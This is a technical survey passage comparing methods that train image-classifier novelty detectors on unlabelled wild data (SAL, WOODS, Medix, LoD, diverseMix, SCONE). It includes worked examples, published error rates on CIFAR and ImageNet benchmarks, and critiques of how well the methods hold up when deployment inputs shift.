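WOODS trains its detector to reject every wild image, although at $\pi = 0.1$ nine in ten of them are familiar, and relies on a constraint to limit how many familiar images it rejects. The alternative is to first select the wild images that are probably novel, called candidate outliers, and then train an ordinary two-class detector to tell labelled images from these candidates. The remaining wild images are not used in training.

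A filter has two error rates. $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar wild images that it wrongly marks as outliers, and $\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ is the share of novel wild images that it misses.

### How SAL finds candidate outliers

SAL (Separate And Learn), the method that Du and colleagues proposed, filters images by their gradients. For a given image and label, the gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each of the network's weights. If the network already gives the label nearly all of its probability, the gradient is short. SAL uses the weights of a single late layer and works as follows:

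1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient for each labelled image with its true label. The average of these is the reference gradient $\bar\nabla$.
3. For each wild image $\tilde x_i$, treat the classifier's predicted label $\hat y_i$ as correct, compute the gradient and subtract the reference: $d_i = \nabla\ell(\tilde x_i, \hat y_i) - \bar\nabla$.
4. Find the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i \langle v, d_i\rangle^2$. This is the direction in which the wild gradients differ most from the reference, and it is the top singular vector of the matrix with the $d_i$ as columns.
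5. Score each wild image by its squared projection on this direction, $\tau_i = \langle d_i, v\rangle^2$.
6. Choose a threshold $T$ so that 95% of the labelled images score below it. The wild images that score above $T$ are the candidate outliers.
7. Add a linear output $g$ to a copy of the classifier and train for 100 epochs to make $g$ positive on labelled images and negative on candidates. (WOODS uses the opposite sign.) The detection loss is a sigmoid loss with ten times the weight of the classification loss, which stays in so that the network goes on classifying.

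SAL works much better with predicted labels in step 3 than with random ones. In a softmax classifier, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label, and every weight's gradient is a weighted sum of the entries of this vector. If the classifier gives a picture of a cat 99% for "cat", no entry is larger than 0.01 in size, whereas a house number given 50% for "truck" has an entry of size 0.5. With random labels, the cat's label would usually be wrong, so its gradient would be large too. When Du and colleagues used random labels, SAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%.

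For the same reason, the filter will probably miss novel inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. For example, an image of a house number that the classifier labels a truck with 99% confidence also has a small gradient.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the layer has only two weights, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The reference gradient is (0.1, 0.1), and the log contains eight images.

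| Wild image | Gradient | Minus reference | Squared length | Score $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.2, 0.0) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Familiar | (0.0, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Familiar | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Familiar | (0.0, 0.0) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Familiar, hard to classify | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Novel | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
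| Novel | (1.3, 1.7) | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 4 |
| Novel, confidently misclassified | (0.16, 0.18) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To find $v$, add up the squares and products of the entries in the third column. The first entries have squares that sum to 2.0036, the second entries 3.3364, and the products sum to 2.2848. The direction $v$ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.0036 & 2.2848 \\ 2.2848 & 3.3364 \end{pmatrix}.$$

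Multiplying this matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.03, 4.04), which is 5.05 times the same vector. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has an eigenvalue of only 0.29, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first familiar image then scores (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8)² = 0.0004.

With a threshold of 0.05, the filter picks two of the three novel images and misses the confidently misclassified one. It correctly leaves out the familiar image that is hard to classify, because that image's gradient, though long, is at right angles to $v$. A filter that applied the same threshold to the gradient's squared length would have picked that image.

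The method only works if the novel gradients outweigh the familiar ones in the sum. If the log held 21 copies of the hard familiar image instead of one, the eigenvalue for (0.8, −0.6) would be 5.29, which is larger than 5.05, so $v$ would become (0.8, −0.6) and all three novel images would score 0. A single familiar image ten times as far from the reference as the hard one would have the same effect, because the sum squares each projection. Both failures are more likely when novel images are rare.

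Using more directions does not help. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and Textures as the novel dataset, averaging the scores over the top six singular vectors raised FPR95 from 5.73% to 7.78%. A single direction shared by all classes did about as well as computing a reference gradient and a direction for each predicted class.

### How pure the candidate set is

Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors on the same pair of datasets. At $\pi = 0.1$, $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ was 0.037 and $\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ was 0.30. In a log of 10,000 images, the filter would therefore pick 700 of the 1,000 novel images and 333 of the 9,000 familiar ones, so about 68% of the candidates are truly novel. In general,

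$$\text{purity} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{ERR}_{\text{out}})}{\pi\,(1-\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}}.$$

The purity column below applies this formula to the published error rates.

| Novel share $\pi$ | $\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ | $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ | Purity | FPR95 of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 68% | 5.73% |
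| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.048 | 99% | 5.88% |

At $\pi = 0.01$, the error rates measured at $\pi = 0.1$ would give 70 novel candidates and 366 familiar ones, a purity of 16%. If $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ were 5%, the value the threshold is meant to achieve, purity would be 12%. Purity could be even lower, because $\text{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ rose as $\pi$ fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Du and colleagues did not test any $\pi$ below 0.05.

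FPR95 barely changes even though purity rises from 52% to 99%. A likely reason is that the familiar images among the candidates have unusually high scores. At $\pi = 0.1$ they make up 32% of the candidates, but images with such high scores make up only 5% of the labelled set, so the detector learns to reject them. They fit within the 5% of familiar images that the detector can reject under FPR95. A user who can reject only 1% of familiar inputs would probably see a larger effect from purity.

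The filter misses 30% of the textures, yet the trained detector accepts only 5.73% of the test textures. None of the missed images are in the detector's training set, so the network must generalise to them from the textures that the filter caught. This is plausible when all the novel inputs are of one broad kind. If a log contained both textures and house numbers and the filter caught only the textures, the detector would have no examples of house numbers to learn from. This problem cannot appear in the standard benchmark, which uses one novel dataset per run.

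### Results and the cost in accuracy

These are the results on CIFAR-100 in the stationary setting at $\pi = 0.1$, with FPR95 averaged over the five novel datasets.

| Method | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAL | 1.88% | 73.71% |
| WOODS-alt | 7.80% | 75.22% |
| Outlier exposure on the whole mixture | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| SAL with a GradNorm filter | 23.84% | 73.89% |
| SAL's filter score used as the detector | 33.58% | 75.96% |

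Places365 accounts for 88% of SAL's lead over WOODS-alt. SAL's FPR95 there is 3.53%, against 29.58% for WOODS-alt. On house numbers and the two LSUN datasets, both methods have an FPR95 close to zero. The filter score alone misses a third of the novel images (last row), so the second round of training is essential.

GradNorm, an older score, measures the length of a gradient instead of its projection on one direction. The gradient comes from a loss that pushes the network's output towards an even spread over the classes. When SAL filters with GradNorm, it does worse than outlier exposure on the unfiltered mixture, so using a poor filter can be worse than not filtering.

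On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues report 0.71% for SAL and 3.77% for WOODS, but the 3.77% is for the energy version of WOODS, whereas their CIFAR-100 figure is for WOODS-alt. WOODS-alt reached 2.76% on CIFAR-10, so SAL's lead over it is about two points instead of three.

SAL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 1.5 points below that of WOODS-alt. The tenfold weight on the detection loss may be part of the reason. Both methods used the same number of labelled images, so that can't explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because SAL's accuracy varied between runs, with a reported spread of 0.78 points.

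SAL also outperformed WOODS when the novel classes resembled the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as novel data, SAL's FPR95 was 24.51% and WOODS's was 38.92%. Fang and colleagues left open whether detection is feasible for this pair. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID data and the other half as novel, the figures were 29.71% and 41.28%. These error rates are much higher than those on the standard benchmark, and they are probably a better guide to performance on logs in which the novel inputs look like the familiar ones.

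### Medix: medians in place of a singular vector

In the worked example, one extreme gradient was enough to turn $v$ in the wrong direction. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, keep SAL's gradients but summarise them with medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Their starting point was an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. As they added house numbers, the median gradient of the pool moved steadily away from the reference gradient of the labelled data. Medix runs this in reverse and removes images so as to bring the median back:

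1. Compute the reference gradient from the labelled images, and a gradient for each wild image under its predicted label, as in SAL.
2. For each weight, take the median gradient over the wild images still in the pool. Measure the distance from this vector of medians to the reference gradient.
3. For each image in the pool, calculate how much the distance would fall if that image were absent.
4. Remove the $k$ images with the largest falls and mark them as candidate outliers.
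5. Repeat from step 2 until no remaining image would reduce the distance by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, or until a maximum number of rounds.
6. Train the detector as in SAL.

The published pseudocode adds each batch to the outlier set only at the start of the next round. The last batch therefore leaves the pool but never reaches the detector, and if there is only one round, the outlier set stays empty.

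Medians also discard information about how far each gradient is from the reference. Suppose there is one weight, the reference gradient is 0 and the pool contains gradients of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The median is 2. Removing either the 3 or the 10 lowers it to 1.5, so both images get the same score, although the 10 is much further from the reference. The score depends on which side of the median the gradient lies. With many weights, an image ranks high if its gradient lies on the side away from the reference for many of them.

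The main practical difficulty is choosing the batch size $k$. Abbas and colleagues tried values from 4,000 to 20,000 and chose among them by OOD performance, which can only be measured with known outliers. The right value also depends on $\pi$. A wild set with 25,000 familiar images contains 25,000 novel ones at $\pi = 0.5$ but only about 2,800 at $\pi = 0.1$, where at least 30% of the first batch would be familiar even with the smallest $k$. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as the novel images, halving $k$ from 20,000 to 10,000 raised FPR95 only from 0.16% to 0.68%, but that test is an easy one. The filter is also slow, taking between 75 and 91 minutes to process about 15,000 wild images on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

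In the main results, which use $\pi = 0.5$, Medix's average FPR95 was 5.42% on CIFAR-100, against 6.74% for WOODS, and 0.80% on CIFAR-10, against 3.40%. Abbas and colleagues claim that Medix consistently outperforms existing methods, but they leave SAL out of their main tables. Du and colleagues report results for SAL at the same $\pi$, with the same network and the same five datasets. These average 1.40% on CIFAR-100, and SAL does better than Medix on every dataset. The mixing may differ, because Abbas and colleagues say that earlier methods fix the ratio of familiar to novel images within each training batch, while Medix draws on a randomly mixed dataset. Random mixing is closer to a real log, but the experiments don't separate its effect from the filter's.

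Medix also provides some evidence on larger images. When the ID data was ImageNet-1k, a dataset of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, Medix and WOODS both detected nearly every image of a house number. On Textures, WOODS had a lower FPR95 than Medix (5.43% against 7.53%), so the two methods' ranking on CIFAR did not hold there.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a simple filter that marks the wild images with the lowest maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and $\pi = 0.5$, the resulting detector had an FPR95 of 35.43% on house numbers and 55.54% on Textures. Outlier exposure on the unfiltered mixture had lower FPR95s of 2.86% and 22.86%, so this filter also gave worse results than no filtering.

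They blame the familiar images among the candidates, but the novel images that the filter misses look more important. If the threshold is set so that the filter marks the least confident 5% of familiar images, the softmax score catches about 15% of house numbers. Half of the log is novel, so about 75% of the candidates are still novel, a higher share than SAL's at $\pi = 0.1$. But the other 85% of the house numbers are absent from training. They contrast this filter with a 12.5% error rate for Medix. That rate comes from a two-dimensional toy example whose novel points lie far from all the familiar ones, so it doesn't indicate the error on photographs.

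### LoD: deliberately wrong labels

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in earlier methods. First, the labelled ID images dominate training, so the network tends to fit novel images into the familiar classes, which is why SAL misses novel images that the network confidently assigns to those classes. Second, users have little basis for choosing the filter's threshold without known novel images.

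LoD (short for loss-difference OOD detection) gives every wild image the same extra label. With $K$ familiar classes, this is class $K+1$. The label is right for novel images and wrong for familiar ones. The filter then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with $K+1$ classes on the labelled and wild images together for 100 epochs. Each batch of 128 contains three labelled images for every wild one.
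2. Record the loss of each wild image during training and average it over the epochs.
3. Use K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide these averages into two groups. The images in the group with the lower losses are the candidate outliers.
4. Train the final detector much as in SAL.

Geng and colleagues rely on the known tendency of networks trained with noisy labels to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. A house number labelled $K+1$ has no competing label, but a cat from the log labelled $K+1$ does, because the labelled set contains similar images labelled "cat".

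An ideal network that has not memorised individual images would have an expected loss for the label $K+1$ of 1.47 on a familiar image and 0 on a novel one. This assumes that $\pi = 0.1$, that the loss is averaged over the whole batch, and that familiar and novel images never overlap. A familiar image then has its true label with weight 0.75 and the label $K+1$ with weight 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the network gives class $K+1$ a probability of 0.225/0.975, or 23%. For a novel image, the probability is 100%.

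With six wild images for every labelled one, the familiar image's loss would be only 0.17, and the two groups would be much harder to separate. The experiments show the same tendency. On Places365, FPR95 was 10.50% with this ratio and 3.34% with three labelled images for every wild one. (The formula in the LoD paper averages the labelled and wild parts separately, which would give them equal weight at any ratio. Implementers who want the ratio to have this effect should average over the whole batch.)

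This filter is similar to the classifier that Garg and colleagues train to separate labelled from wild inputs. They use an estimate of $\pi$ to choose how many familiar-looking inputs to set aside, while LoD uses K-means.

K-means sets the threshold automatically, halfway between the averages of the two groups, and its position depends on $\pi$. Suppose the losses of familiar images follow a normal distribution and all novel images have a loss five standard deviations below the familiar average, which is a wide gap. At $\pi = 0.1$, the best division into two groups marks about 1% of familiar images as outliers. At $\pi = 0.01$, it marks about 45% of them, because so few novel images hardly affect the result and K-means splits the familiar group instead. Only about 2% of the candidates would then be novel. SAL's threshold, set on labelled images, at least keeps $\text{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ near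 5%.

### Are the comparisons like for like?

On the standard benchmark, Geng and colleagues use the same design as Du and colleagues and report the same figures for the older methods as the SAL paper. The figures below are average FPR95 on CIFAR-100. The WOODS figure at $\pi = 0.1$ is for WOODS-alt.

| Method | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ | $\pi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.89% | 14.26% | 7.10% |
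| WOODS | 7.80% | 6.74% | 3.64% |
| Medix | not reported | 5.42% | not reported |
| SAL | 1.88% | 1.40% | 1.75% |
| LoD | 1.63% | 1.05% | 0.65% |

At $\pi = 0.1$, LoD leads SAL by only a quarter of a point, and its ID accuracy of 73.85% is practically the same as SAL's. The benchmark is nearly saturated, since LoD's reported FPR95 is 0% on three of the five datasets.

Geng and colleagues therefore built harder tests in which the familiar and novel classes mostly come from the same dataset, and ran the older methods with their published code. In one test, six CIFAR-10 classes are familiar and the other four are novel. At $\pi = 0.1$, FPR95 was 2.56% for LoD, 12.95% for SAL, 30.83% for outlier exposure and 32.33% for WOODS. In another, 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are familiar and 180 are novel. FPR95 there was 47.61% for LoD, 48.35% for SAL and 74.60% for WOODS.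 LoD led SAL more clearly in AUROC, at 91.55% against 86.71%. Even with the best filter in this test, the detector accepts almost half of the novel images when they are varied and similar to the familiar ones.

In the CIFAR-10 test, SAL's FPR95 stayed at about 13% whether $\pi$ was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, while outlier exposure improved from 30.83% to 6.40%. One possible explanation is that SAL's filter consistently misses some kinds of novel image, such as those the classifier wrongly assigns to a familiar class with high confidence, and a larger novel share would not correct that. LoD's filter learns from the novel images themselves, which would explain why it does better here, though the paper doesn't report how many images of each class the filters caught.

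### Choosing between filtering and constrained training

If a log resembles the data in these experiments and at least 5% of its inputs are novel, a filter is the better starting point. Even at $\pi = 0.05$, SAL had a lower average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 than WOODS (2.8% against 9.3%). SAL takes little compute to try, since its filter needs only one gradient per image from a classifier the user already has. LoD needs another training run but is less likely to overlook confident mistakes.

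Before training the detector, the user can check the filter without labelling anything, by comparing how often it marks wild images and held-out ID images. If SAL's filter marks 10.3% of the wild images and 3.7% of the held-out ones, then under the contamination model familiar images account for at most 3.7 of the 10.3 percentage points, so at least 64% of the marked wild images are novel. If it marks only 4.4% of the wild images, the guaranteed share falls to about 16%. The classifier must not have trained on the held-out images, because it is usually more confident about its training images, and their gradients are shorter.

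Filtering also makes labelling more productive. At a purity of 68%, a random sample of 200 candidates contains about 136 novel images, while 200 images from the unfiltered log at $\pi = 0.1$ contain about 20. The user should also label some of the discarded images. At SAL's error rates, about 33 in every 1,000 of them would be novel. If most of these are of a kind absent from the candidates, the detector probably won't learn to recognise that kind, and WOODS becomes more attractive because it trains on the whole log.

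Constrained training is also preferable when classification accuracy is the priority, or when rare but valid inputs must be accepted. A filter picks out a disproportionate share of familiar but unusual inputs as candidates, and the detector then learns to reject them. In a hospital, these could be scans of patients with a rare form of a known disease. WOODS trains on wild data in which such scans appear at their natural frequency, and its constraint penalises rejecting the labelled ones.

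The published experiments offer little guidance when novel inputs make up less than about 5% of the log. Most of SAL's candidates are then familiar inputs, and K-means may split the log in the wrong place, but the error bound for WOODS also grows as $1/\pi$. A user could train both kinds of detector, set each to accept 95% of held-out ID inputs, and keep the one that accepts fewer held-out wild inputs. The two counts will differ very little when novel inputs are this rare, so the comparison needs a very large log.

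## When deployment inputs do not match the assumptions

WOODS, SAL and LoD all treat differences between the log and the labelled set as signs of novelty, so they can make errors when conditions change. In a real stream, new kinds of input can appear after training, familiar inputs can start to look different, and the mix of familiar classes can change.

### Novel inputs that the log did not contain

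Like outlier exposure, WOODS detects house numbers far less well when the log contains random web images instead of house numbers, with its FPR95 rising from 0.52% to 71.67%. The table compares these results from Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which use CIFAR-100 as ID data and $\pi = 0.1$, with two scores that need only ID data. ASH, which alters the classifier's internal activations before computing a score, was the best ID-only method on CIFAR-100 in the comparison by Du and colleagues.

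| Test outliers | Energy, ID data only | ASH, ID data only | WOODS, web images in the log | WOODS, test outliers in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82% | 21.36% | 71.67% | 0.52% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.47% | 68.18% | 59.27% | 0.38% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.32% | 15.27% | 15.03% | 0.93% |
| Textures | 79.41% | 40.87% | 61.38% | 17.92% |
| Places365 | 80.56% | 68.37% | 64.19% | 37.90% |
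| Average | 72.12% | 42.81% | 54.31% | 11.53% |

When the log contained web images instead of the right outliers, WOODS improved on the energy score by less than a third as much. On average it also did worse than ASH, which used no outliers. ASH had twice as many labelled images to learn from, and its lead comes entirely from house numbers and textures. Even so, a detector trained on wild data may well be worse than a good ID-only score when a new kind of input arrives. Increasing the share of novel inputs in the wild data hardly helps, since WOODS still accepted 62.13% of the house numbers when the wild data consisted only of web images.

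Performance drops less when the familiar classes are easier to recognise. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data, with the same web images making up a tenth of the wild data. Over the five unseen datasets, FPR95 averaged 7.50% for SAL and 9.64% for WOODS, compared with 0.71% and 3.77% when the wild data contained the test outliers. Both averages are below the 10.30% of the best ID-only method in that paper, though only narrowly for WOODS. WOODS had a slightly higher average AUROC than SAL (97.88% against 97.47%), so SAL's lead depends on the threshold.

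Even a change in how images are prepared can matter. Du and colleagues also ran a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one cropped and one resized. The wild data contained one version and the test used the other. SAL's FPR95 was 43.11% on the resized images and 19.30% on the cropped ones. Two earlier methods did much worse, the better of them reaching 57.52% and 29.48%, but SAL's error rates are still high for two versions of the same dataset.

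A user can measure the problem by training on older logs and testing on inputs from the newest log that people have confirmed are novel. If the detector misses many of them, retraining on recent logs will help with kinds that have already appeared. For kinds that have not yet appeared, it makes sense to also run an ID-only score and reject any input that either the score or the trained detector rejects. If each rejects 2.5% of held-out familiar inputs, together they reject at most 5%.

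### Making the training outliers more varied

Another way to prepare for unseen kinds is to train on a wider range of outliers. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, give a theoretical argument for this. They bound a detector's error on test data by a sum of terms, most of which are the usual ones: the error on the training samples, a term that good training can bring close to zero, and terms for the complexity of the set of detectors and the sample size. The remaining term is specific to the mismatch:

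$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\,\big|h(x) - h^{*}(x)\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ contains all the detectors that do best on ID data and the training outliers, and $h^{*}$ is a detector that does best on the test data. Training could produce any detector in $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$, so the bound has to hold for the worst of them.

Suppose half of the test inputs are novel, split evenly among house numbers, textures and scenes. If the training outliers are all house numbers, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ can still contain a detector that accepts every texture and scene. This detector disagrees with a perfect one on a third of the test inputs. Adding textures to the training outliers removes this detector from the set, and the worst remaining one disagrees on a sixth. Adding more kinds of outlier can only shrink the set, so it can never raise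 this term.

The argument holds only if some detector in the set is perfect on all novel inputs. Otherwise, the detectors that do best on more kinds of outlier need not be among those that do best on fewer, so the sets may not be nested. The theorem also concerns an upper bound on the error, so the error of the trained detector may not fall. And it covers adding new kinds to an existing set of outliers, whereas a user with a fixed budget has to collect fewer examples of each kind to include more kinds.

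Yao and colleagues tested that last case with CIFAR-100 as ID data. When they used a fixed number of outlier images, a tenth of their full set, and drew them from fewer categories, detection got much worse for every method they tried. When they kept all 1,000 categories and reduced the number of images, performance stayed fairly stable. This fits the earlier finding by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that the variety of outlier data mattered more than the amount.

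If no further outliers are available, Yao and colleagues blend the ones they have. Their method, diverseMix, draws pairs of outliers $x_i$ and $x_j$ and trains on $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, a weighted average of the two images. It draws $\lambda$ at random from a beta distribution whose mean depends on each image's negative energy, a measure of how familiar the image is to the current network. If the negative energies are 6 and 4 and the temperature is 1, the first image gets an average weight of $e^6/(e^6+e^4)$, or 88%. The blends therefore stay close to the outliers that the network still recognises poorly.

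With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and a reduced version of ImageNet as outliers, average FPR95 on six other datasets was 16.30% without blending, 12.56% with ordinary random blending and 8.51% with diverseMix. The gain was smaller on larger photographs. When 200 ImageNet classes were familiar and the other 800 served as outliers, average FPR95 was 53.07% with diverseMix and 56.61% with outlier exposure. On the test images least like the familiar classes, outlier exposure did no better than the maximum softmax probability without outliers (54.95% against 54.51%), while diverseMix reached 48.58%.

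All these experiments used clean outliers. Blending unfiltered wild data would work much less well, because at $\pi = 0.1$ only 1% of random pairs from the log contain two novel images, while 81% contain two familiar ones. Among SAL's candidates, which are 68% novel, about 46% of pairs contain two novel images and 10% contain two familiar ones. Filtering first is therefore essential, but none of these experiments shows how well the method tolerates the familiar images that remain.

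Blending outliers can produce a familiar input, even when the outliers are clean. For example, if familiar inputs are numbers near 0 and the outliers are near −5 and 5, an equal blend of one outlier from each group is near 0. Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind, but it could still belong to a familiar class. The risk is probably small for photographs, because the average of two pictures rarely looks like a clear picture of something else.

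### Familiar inputs that look different

A detector of novel classes should accept a photograph of a truck in fog if trucks are a known class. Suppose that 70% of a log consists of clear photographs of known classes, 20% of fogged photographs of the same classes and 10% of novel images, and that the labelled set contains only clear photographs. The table compares three detectors on WOODS's training objective, which is the share of the log that the detector accepts. Each detector accepts 95% of clear photographs.

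| Detector rejects | Share of the log accepted |
|---|---|
| All novel images, no fogged ones | 86.5% |
| All fogged images, no novel ones | 76.5% |
| All novel and all fogged images | 66.5% |

Since a lower share counts as better, the objective favours a detector that misses every novel image over one that correctly accepts every fogged image. If the network can recognise both novel and fogged images, it will learn to reject both. The detector in the last row rejects 100 novel, 200 fogged and 35 clear images out of every 1,000 inputs, so 70% of its alarms are false. Its FPR95 would still be 0%, because the usual test set contains no fogged images.

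The classifier can lose accuracy too, because WOODS computes the energy from the classifier's logits. When training raises the energy of a fogged truck, it lowers the logit for "truck" along with the rest. Bai and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10, using Gaussian noise (random speckle) instead of fog. In their default setting, half of the wild data is noisy CIFAR-10 images, a tenth is novel and the rest is clean. With house numbers as the novel images, WOODS classified 52.76% of noisy images correctly, compared with 75.05% for the ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure classified 37.61% correctly, and its energy version 20.74%.

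Accuracy on clean images and FPR95 did not reveal the loss of accuracy on noisy images. Clean accuracy was 94.86% for WOODS and 94.84% for the ordinary classifier, and FPR95 was 2.11%. The loss grew with the share of noisy images in the wild data. WOODS's accuracy on noisy images was 76.44% when the wild data contained none, 73.65% when they made up a tenth of it and 65.55% when they made up a fifth. The loss also depended on the novel data, for reasons that are unclear. When cropped LSUN scenes replaced house numbers, WOODS's accuracy on noisy images was 76.90%.

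### SCONE's energy margin

SCONE, the method that Bai and colleagues propose, describes the wild data as a mixture of three distributions:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{out}}.$$

$P_{\text{cov}}$ contains inputs of known classes whose appearance has changed, and $\pi_c$ and $\pi_s$ are the shares of changed and novel inputs. SCONE uses the same training problem as WOODS, except for the limit on rejecting labelled images. It penalises a labelled image when its energy rises above a negative margin $\eta$, rather than above 0 as in WOODS. The reject loss on labelled images becomes $\sigma(w(E-\eta))$, and the accept loss on wild images is unchanged.

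Suppose $w = 1$ and a clean photograph has an energy of −5. Without a margin, its reject loss is 0.007, so lowering the energy further would barely reduce the loss. With $\eta = -10$, the loss is 0.993, and training has to push the energy well below −10 to make it small. Bai and colleagues observed such a shift in clean images, from about −5 to about −16. Noisy images have similar internal features, so their energy falls as well. Near −16 the accept loss is almost flat, so the part of the objective that would otherwise make the network reject noisy images has hardly any effect on them.

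Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proposition for two classes. Let $f$ be the difference between the two logits, and fix the logits at $f/2$ and $-f/2$. The energy is then $-\log(e^{f/2}+e^{-f/2})$. If it is below $\eta$, it follows that $|f| > -2\eta - 2\log 2$, so a very negative $\eta$ keeps clean images far from the boundary between the classes. Now assume that every changed image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a clean image of the same class, measured on the network's internal features, and that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the network classifies all clean images correctly and

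$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta,$$

then $f$ has the same sign for the changed image as for its clean neighbour, and the network classifies both correctly.

The proposition also states that the detector accepts every changed image, but this is trivially true in this model. The sum $e^{f/2}+e^{-f/2}$ is never below 2, so the energy never exceeds −0.69, and a detector with its threshold at zero would accept every input, including all novel ones. The claim about classification depends on $L$ staying fixed. Doubling all the logits lowers the energy, but it also doubles $L$ and leaves every decision unchanged. A stricter margin therefore helps only if the network becomes more certain without becoming proportionally more sensitive to small changes, and whether this happens has to be tested experimentally.

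The table gives the results with house numbers as the novel images, $\pi_c = 0.5$ and $\pi_s = 0.1$.

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Share of wild data rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 2.11% | 58.49% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 2.56% | 57.53% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 3.19% | 55.54% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 10.86% | 17.30% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 19.04% | 16.23% |

House numbers make up only 10% of the wild data. Without a margin, the detector rejected 58% of the wild data, so CIFAR-10 images rejected by mistake made up at least 48% of it. With $\eta = -10$, the detector rejected 17%, so they made up at least 7%. The margin removes most of the false alarms, but it also makes the detector accept about five times as many house numbers.

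The user can also choose $\eta$ without labels by using the last column. Bai and colleagues train with several margins and look for a sudden fall in the share of held-out wild data that the detector rejects. Here the fall occurs between margins of −2 and −10, and they take it as a sign that the detector has stopped rejecting the changed images.

The higher error on novel inputs can cancel much of the benefit of using wild data. On cropped LSUN scenes, SCONE's FPR95 was 10.23%, compared with 8.26% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier trained without wild data. On Places365, SCONE's was 37.56% and the energy score's was 40.14%. The trade-off was similar on larger photographs, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data. SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 65.34%, compared with 44.46% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was 27.13%, compared with 10.50%.

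SCONE's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images also rose with their share of the wild data, from 76.52% when there were none to 86.18% when they made up 90%. This is surprising, because these images have no labels and the objective still penalises accepting them. Part of the gain may come from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from its training batches. Those statistics fit noisy images better when the batches contain many of them. The experiments do not test this explanation. They also mainly use one kind of noise, applied to every changed image, whereas a real log would probably contain several kinds of change at once.

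### Telling changed inputs from novel ones

The labelled set and the log are not enough to determine which unfamiliar-looking images are valid. If someone decided that fogged trucks were a separate class, the right answer would change even though both samples stayed the same. To fill this gap, SCONE relies on the assumption that changed images resemble clean ones more closely than novel images do.

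*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) expresses this assumption as a graph. Each node is an altered copy of an image, such as a crop or a version with distorted colours. Two copies are strongly linked if both could have come from the same original, and images with the same known label get an additional link. The network's features come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths, so strongly linked images end up close together. In practice, the network learns these features from a contrastive loss, which pulls linked pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

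The example has labelled sketches of angels and tigers, unlabelled paintings of both, and pandas as the novel class. Let $\rho$ be the probability that altering an image gives one of the same class and style, $\alpha$ the probability that only the style changes, and $\beta$ the probability that only the class changes. If the chances of changing both, or of turning an angel or tiger into a panda, are negligible, then before labels are added the graph links an angel sketch to an angel painting with strength $2\rho\alpha$ and to a tiger sketch with strength $2\rho\beta$. The painting is closer when $\alpha > \beta$, meaning that alterations change only the style more often than only the class. Pandas have no links to the other images, but they would be linked to tigers if alterations could easily make a panda look like a tiger.

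Across five novel datasets, Wang and Li report an average FPR95 that is 8.34% lower than SCONE's. Their theory measures detection by the average squared distance between the features of familiar and novel images, which is only a rough guide to the error rate. If half of the novel images lie extremely far away and the other half overlap with familiar ones, this average is large although the detector misses half of them. (In their printed loss, the weights for labelled and unlabelled links appear in each other's places, which implementers should correct.)

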